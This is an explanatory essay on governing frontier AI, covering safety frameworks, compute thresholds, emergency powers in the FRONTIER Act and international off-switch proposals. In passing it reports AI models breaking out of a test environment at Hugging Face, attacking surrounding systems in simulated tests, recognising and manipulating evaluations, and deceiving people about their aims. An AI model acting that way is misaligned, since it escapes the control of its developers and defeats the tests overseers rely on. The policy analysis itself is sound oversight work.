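Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for how well their frameworks described who decides whether to release a model, but all 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk is acceptable. Plans for preventing loss of control had a median score of 6% and usually described research that a company hoped to do rather than safeguards it would use. Most companies also said only that they "may" pause development under certain conditions.

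The grades measure what companies have written rather than how safely they behave. A careful company with a short document could score worse than one that ignores its impressive document. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. They based their criteria on SaferAI's own proposal, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they describe it as an aspirational standard. The scores are therefore better for comparing companies and finding gaps than for deciding whether any company is safe enough. The scores also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

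### If-then commitments in law

Governments have started to require such frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that the EU's code of practice asks developers to define risk tiers based on measurable capabilities. At least one tier must describe capabilities that no current model has, and developers must estimate when they might pass the highest tier. This gives the authorities time to plan for a capability that does not exist yet.

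California's SB 53 requires developers to publish frameworks describing their capability thresholds and the safeguards they will use when a model passes them, and to follow what they publish. New York's RAISE Act is similar. China requires safety assessments before public release, but these mainly concern content and security. A voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can stop development or release. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China make such frameworks compulsory for its frontier developers.

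### Why laws count training compute

Any such law must also define which models or companies it covers. The EU and American thresholds are both set in training compute, at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations respectively. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models above the American threshold to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. SB 1047 used that threshold as a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4.

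Legislators chose training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold but only about a quarter of the American one. Developers cannot test capabilities that early, because there is no model to test yet.

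Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so a government can find out who is preparing one. For several years, more computing power and data also improved models fairly predictably. Compute thresholds therefore let regulators focus on a few rich companies and leave ordinary users alone.

Reasoning models weaken the connection between training compute and ability, because the same model can perform better when a customer gives it more computing power to work through a problem. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in September 2024, was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

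It has also become harder to say what counts as training. Developers once spent about 99% of training computing power on the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, observers thought that later stages took 10% to 20%. Companies may also use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point, and it is unclear whether the computing power used for these should count. If future models keep learning after release, almost all of their computing power might count as training. A legislature can settle these questions, but two states may settle them differently, and companies have a reason to prefer definitions that keep their models below the threshold.

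The EU partly remedies this by also letting the Commission designate a model based on its capabilities. Caputo doubts this will be enough if many more companies start producing frontier models, because the AI Office has limited staff and would need to know which models to examine.

A compute threshold can still be useful if regulators use it only to choose which models to test, and base the required safeguards on the test results. There is a good case for setting the threshold low, because failing to test a dangerous model could be catastrophic, while an unnecessary test only wastes some money. But more companies cross a fixed threshold each year as computing power becomes cheaper, and a small agency could spend its time on models that are no longer near the frontier.

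### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-based rules would avoid much of this. The rules could apply based on a company's annual spending on computing power as well as on research. A regulator would not have to count the operations behind each model, and a company could not escape the rules by building a small but very capable model. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies build frontier systems.

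A law of this kind could also cover dangers that do not come from a particular model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee. American financial and insurance law already regulates companies whose products change quickly. The Hugging Face intrusion also supports this approach, because the danger came from how OpenAI ran its tests as well as from what its models could do.

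Rules that cover only large companies can miss dangerous models built by small ones. A small company might copy a leading model cheaply, or retrain an open-weight model for cyberattacks, without spending enough for the law to apply. SB 53 combines company and model thresholds by applying its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. This protects small firms but exempts any company that doesn't meet both conditions. A law could instead cover every large developer and let a regulator add smaller ones whose models pass a capability threshold.

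### When the tests stop working

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

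The easier tests that Karnofsky describes are bound to stop being useful in this way. They can clear a weak model quickly, but once models pass them, developers need slower and more expensive experiments just when they have less time. Developers can partly solve this by adding safeguards whenever they are uncertain, as OpenAI did when it tightened its controls because it could not rule out the Critical level. Since October 2024, Anthropic has required a positive argument that its models are far from a threshold. This approach protects against poor tests but also imposes safeguards on some harmless models, so people who doubt the danger now give up more by agreeing to the commitment.

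Models that recognise when they are being tested are harder to deal with. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built simulated tests to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Astra may be better behaved or better at recognising a test, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Monitoring models during real work provides other evidence, but much of it becomes available only after the developer has started using the model.

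### When the thresholds move

A threshold restrains a developer only if it stays in place when a model reaches it. xAI's draft framework from February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, from August, did not. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded the draft thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. For one threshold, Google DeepMind's framework once gave the example of AI that could double the pace of AI progress seen from 2020 to 2024. A later version refers only to a substantial acceleration over historical rates.

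*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that people in 2020 would have agreed to pause if a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, so the essay argues that companies should pause now. But nobody made that promise, and someone who writes a threshold today knows which ones models have already passed. The essay is more convincing as a warning that people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them.

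Some thresholds should change. In 2024 Anthropic decided that the level of autonomous ability it had chosen as a threshold did not require stronger safeguards, and used it to trigger further tests instead. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions after February's rewrite, so companies find much to revise. Stelling and colleagues want them to publish a record of each change with their reasons, as Anthropic did for version 3.0. A law could go further by delaying any weaker threshold for several months, or by not applying it to models that have already crossed the warning line.

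### When nobody outside can enforce the promise

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. At its early 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic earned that much in less than 20 minutes. The law also makes precise promises riskier than vague ones, because a developer that says it "may" pause has not clearly violated its framework if it doesn't. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is still unclear.

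Some frameworks also let a company weigh its model's risks against those of competitors' models. Suppose four companies have equally dangerous models, and each reasons that releasing its own would add little risk because people could get the same help from the other three. All four may then release their models, though none would have done so alone. Karnofsky expected that if-then commitments would eventually need regulation, independent auditors and probably international coordination. A regulator could set one threshold for every developer in its jurisdiction and reject a competitor's conduct as an excuse, but it would have to be able to test the models itself or check other people's tests.

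## Can a government prepare now without deciding what to forbid?

A regulator that checks developers' tests needs expert staff, access to models and legal authority. A government can put all three in place before it decides which capabilities to restrict. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, who work on AI law, built a strategy around this idea in April 2026 and called it radical optionality.

### The case for preparing

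Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, has a real chance of arriving within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or which rules would suit them. Governments will have to oversee them at some point because they would have military as well as civilian uses. Building institutions that can do this well takes years.

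They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on being able to regulate later. Taxpayers would bear nearly all the expense, and developers would hardly notice. If AI progress stalled, most of the preparation would be unnecessary. If dire risks appeared, governments would write binding rules, knowing more than they do now.

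The argument depends most on the fourth assumption, because a government that could build capacity in a few weeks would have no reason to start early. Winter and Bullock support it by listing the slow steps, such as recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure testing. Britain's AI institute, founded in 2023, was testing frontier models by 2024, which suggests that some of these steps take less than "years". But the British government has still not given anyone the power to act on the results.

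The case for spending almost without limit is weaker. Winter and Bullock write that a 5% chance of some benefit would justify a measure even if the money were otherwise wasted, but that depends on the size of the benefit. Suppose a $1 billion measure has a 5% chance of working, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If success lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, the measure's expected benefit is $5 billion. If success lowers it by a tenth of a point, the expected benefit is $500 million, less than the measure costs. Political capital is also scarcer than money, since a legislature that works on one AI bill for a year has less time for another.

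### How preparation shortens lead time

Suppose a government with no testers or testing methods receives a warning. It needs 12 months to pass a law, nine to hire testers and six for the testers to develop their methods. If it takes these steps one after another, it can't give a developer an order for 27 months. A government that already has the testers and methods needs only the 12 months to pass the law. If the legislature has also granted a reserve power, the government has to wait only until officials decide that the conditions for using it are met.

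Reporting requirements shorten the time officials spend finding out what is happening. Under a reporting rule, companies confidentially send an agency more sensitive details than a transparency law would have them publish. An agency that already receives test results knows how to read them and has a secure place to keep them. The Biden administration proposed such a rule, but the government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Producing the information would have taken more work, but developers already did much of that work for their own purposes. None of the companies that commented on the proposal objected to the basic idea.

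Whistleblower protection matters when a company knows about a danger and has not reported it. California law already protects most employees of American frontier developers when they report lawbreaking, but a company with a dangerous model may not be breaking any law. Winter and Bullock think it would probably have been legal to release a model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview without warning anyone. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job is to assess, manage or address those risks. A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone at an AI company who told the government about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, whether or not anyone had broken the law.

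Evaluators learn their work by testing today's models, so a government that funds this testing now won't have to develop its methods during an emergency. Winter and Bullock want Congress to establish in law CAISI, the American testing institute, increase its funding and help independent testing organisations grow.

Hiring is the hardest step to speed up with money alone. Private salaries can be many times what a government pays, and American federal hiring is cumbersome. The EU faces pressure to hire proportionally from all its member states. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private experts the US government could call on in an emergency. The corps would be quick to assemble, but many members would probably come from the companies they would have to judge.

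The government can publish voluntary security standards for protecting model parameters now, so that a later law can make them compulsory without waiting for a committee to draft them. The US Defense Department already requires its contractors to meet cybersecurity standards, and the government could do the same for AI developers that want federal contracts. Good security also keeps open the option of restricting a model later, because a government gains little from delaying a model that a rival state has already stolen.

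Finally, a legislature can let an agency update the definitions in a law. SB 1047 would have written its minimum training cost of $100 million into the statute. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model whose base model had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but it shows how a company could build a strong model that the law wouldn't cover. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than a legislature could pass a new bill.

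### The staff, money and access that exist

Public AI institutes vary greatly in size. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, while Congress allotted the American institute up to $10 million for the 2024 budget year. Winter and Bullock put British funding in 2026 at still roughly ten times the American level. The European Commission counted more than 125 people in its AI Office in 2025, including technical specialists, lawyers, economists and administrators.

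Their access to models differs too. The British and American institutes test models before release, sometimes jointly, because developers agree to it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that after Mythos, the White House ordered a programme in which the National Security Agency would lead tests of offensive cyber capability, but that this is also voluntary. The AI Office has the strongest legal position of the three because it can demand access by law, but most frontier developers are based in the United States. The US government has jurisdiction over those developers but far less money for testing than Britain has.

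In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of their Great American AI Act. It would have made CAISI a regulator with the power to write rules and given it $100 million a year, close to the British level of funding.

The draft would also have let CAISI license private auditors, a way to gain capacity without hiring. Bullock warns that this works only if the government supervises them closely. Illinois's new law requires audits but gives no agency clear authority to write rules for auditors, and each developer pays its own auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete for customers by being lenient. A federal agency could set conflict-of-interest rules and withdraw the licence of an auditor that was too lenient, but it would need to employ enough experts to recognise a bad audit.

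### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's provisions on catastrophic risk into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill adds a reserve power that the essay on radical optionality did not propose. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

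The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model has to do this in one of three ways:

- It gives help that is not publicly available with a biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
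- It evades the control of its developer or user.

"Imminent" means only that the risk is "present or impending". The power applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue. It also covers training and internal use, so officials could act before a model is released. Even at that stage, a model that escapes its developer's control may be dangerous.

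The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The company would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too close. The order would last at most 45 days. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to decide, so a company that waited until the tenth day might leave the secretary only five days to issue a final order. A final order would need a written finding explaining its factual basis. It would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. Together, the two orders could stop a model for up to 135 days before any renewal.

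At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. No court could suspend a provisional order unless the company argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. A federal court in Washington could overturn an arbitrary or unlawful final order, but the order would normally stay in force during the case. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

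A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation for each day it continued. The largest developers have annual revenue of tens of billions of dollars, so the fine alone might not deter them. Anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed someone else to, could also be imprisoned for up to ten years, which would probably be a stronger deterrent.

The secretary could learn of a danger from auditors. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, each of the largest developers would have to retain a licensed auditor with access to its unredacted records. An auditor who decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

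The bill sets no waiting period for emergency orders, so the secretary could issue them before the government has the means to use them well. The rules for licensing auditors would take up to 180 days, and companies would have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks. The bill also doesn't provide the $100 million a year that the June draft would have given CAISI. A secretary who had to act in the first months would therefore depend on much the same staff and information as the government has now.

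The bill is also less flexible than Winter and Bullock recommend. Officials could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law before the secretary could stop one.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), which tracks the FRONTIER Act, showed no action in September beyond the bill's referral to two House committees. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let states keep stricter laws. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and Trahan might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

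Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not published the full text by the end of November. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's broader legislation before the new Congress opened on 3 January.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a rival proposal for a reserve power, had not passed either. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began in a test of an unreleased model, so the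 bill might not have applied to it.

The FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to report a loss of control like this one, even if it caused no damage. Stopping the model would have been harder. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that officials could see a great deal but act only on large events. To issue an order after the break-in, the secretary would have had to find that the model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

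### Staged approval and an international off switch

Under both bills, a developer may continue until an official orders it to stop. Under staged approval, a developer would instead need permission for each large increase in the scale of training. Anderljung suggested a similar approach in 2023, which would limit each new model to a fixed multiple of the last one shown to be safe. If the multiple were three, a company that wanted to go from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations, a hundredfold increase, would need five approvals, because four would allow only an 81-fold increase. At four months per review, the reviews alone would take 20 months. With a multiple of ten, the company would need two approvals, and the reviews would take eight months.

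Staged approval protects the public better when the evidence is unclear, because an undecided regulator withholds permission. But the regulator has to know from the start what counts as safe enough, and any delay in its work delays the companies. Staged approval is therefore a binding licensing system rather than a way to prepare for one. It also uses training compute to define its stages, and compute has become a less reliable guide to capability.

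Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed an international version of the reserve power in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Governments would build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI development in many countries at once. They would build it before agreeing to a halt, although Barnett and Scher want a halt to follow. Governments would need to know where the most advanced chips were and be able to check what their owners used them for.

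Foreign rivals can carry on despite any national order, and an off switch would address that weakness. But it would take much longer to build than an American agency. Each government would have to let others inspect its data centres before knowing whether the others would ever agree to stop. A similar disagreement about who should act first helped defeat the Baruch Plan. The switch would become less useful if developers could train dangerous models on fewer or more widely scattered chips, so it might no longer work if governments put off building it.

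| Arrangement | Who decides | What happens if nobody decides | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of commerce | The developer continues | Evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security, after consulting commerce and intelligence officials | The developer continues | A working means of shutdown at each company |
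| Staged approval | A licensing regulator | The developer waits | Tests that can justify an approval |
| International off switch | Participating governments | Developers continue | Chip monitoring and an agreement between states |

### Does preparation postpone the hard decision?

Someone who wants strict limits now can object that radical optionality requires companies to give up almost nothing, and that several developers have even asked for some of its measures. A government could spend years hiring experts and reading reports while companies released more and more dangerous models, and then point to its preparations as proof that it had acted.

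Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stronger rules should support these measures while they campaign for more. They consider an international ban on frontier development unrealistic in the near future, and any such ban would also need inspectors, information and security standards. This is a good answer as long as preparation does not make strict rules less likely. It is less convincing to someone who thinks the next model could escape human control, because better-informed officials are no help if they lack the power to stop that model.

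Preparation can also require major concessions. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years in return for the new federal capacity. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that this trade made it harmful overall as written.

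His objection follows from the strategy. Congress passes few laws (only 27 in 2023), so if it removed the states' powers and the federal regime then proved inadequate, it might not act again for years. Winter and Bullock want Congress to decide on a federal rule first and override only the state laws that conflict with it. Trahan's November outline protected the states further by leaving their stricter laws in place.

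### Would officials use the powers too readily?

People who want government to stay out of AI have the opposite worry, that an agency with hundreds of AI experts and the power to suspend models will look for reasons to use both. In a short version of the essay, Bullock (2026) compares this to giving the government a hammer and hoping it doesn't start to imagine nails. He admits he can't promise there will be no abuse.

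He and Winter answer that most of their measures could not do much damage. An agency that tests models well can't use a test report to shut down a company. They rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies, and they expect companies to prefer a competent regulator to a panicked one. The export control order of June 2026 supports that last point, because officials acted even though they lacked a suitable power.

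The FRONTIER Act would limit such improvisation. It would provide the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the act, the government would have had to state its grounds for an order like the one in June and hold a hearing if the company asked for one. An administration might still claim to be acting for another reason, such as trade policy, and a court would have to decide its real purpose.

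Supervision by elected officials is a weaker safeguard when those officials are the ones abusing power. Winter and Bullock left a broad expansion of emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason, citing a dispute in which the Department of War appeared to be using emergency authorities to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They suggest instead that governments should use only AI systems built to refuse illegal orders. The FRONTIER Act's time limits, published reasons and court review are meant to limit the same danger, but a 45-day suspension that no court can lift could still badly hurt a company that had only annoyed the president.

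### Who decides that the time has come?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary, a political appointee, would decide. The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but could ignore the advice. Bullock noted in July that Howard Lutnick, the current secretary, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. A successor might be far more easily alarmed. An independent agency might judge more consistently, but a reader replying to Bullock's article pointed out that the Supreme Court had ruled in June 2026 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Congress may therefore find it hard to create an AI regulator that a president cannot control.

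It is just as unclear how much evidence the secretary needs. Suppose a 45-day suspension would cost $2 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss if the danger were real. The suspension would be worth ordering if the chance of danger were above 2%. The bill sets no such threshold, so one secretary could treat a 2% chance as a "foreseeable and material" risk, while another could insist on something close to proof. If the department publishes its testing methods in advance, the secretary must apply them before making a finding, which would make the decision more predictable. But the bill does not require the department to publish them before the power is used, and a provisional order can go ahead without the tests.

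The bill also gives companies more protection against a hasty secretary than it gives the public against inaction. A developer can demand a hearing and go to court, but the section on emergency orders gives nobody a way to challenge the secretary for doing nothing when an auditor warns of an imminent catastrophe. Congress could require a public answer to every warning within a few days. It could also turn the emergency power into an if-then commitment that would automatically suspend any model that passed a stated capability threshold, unless the secretary found it safe. Legislators would then have to agree on the threshold in advance, which is the decision that radical optionality was supposed to let them postpone.
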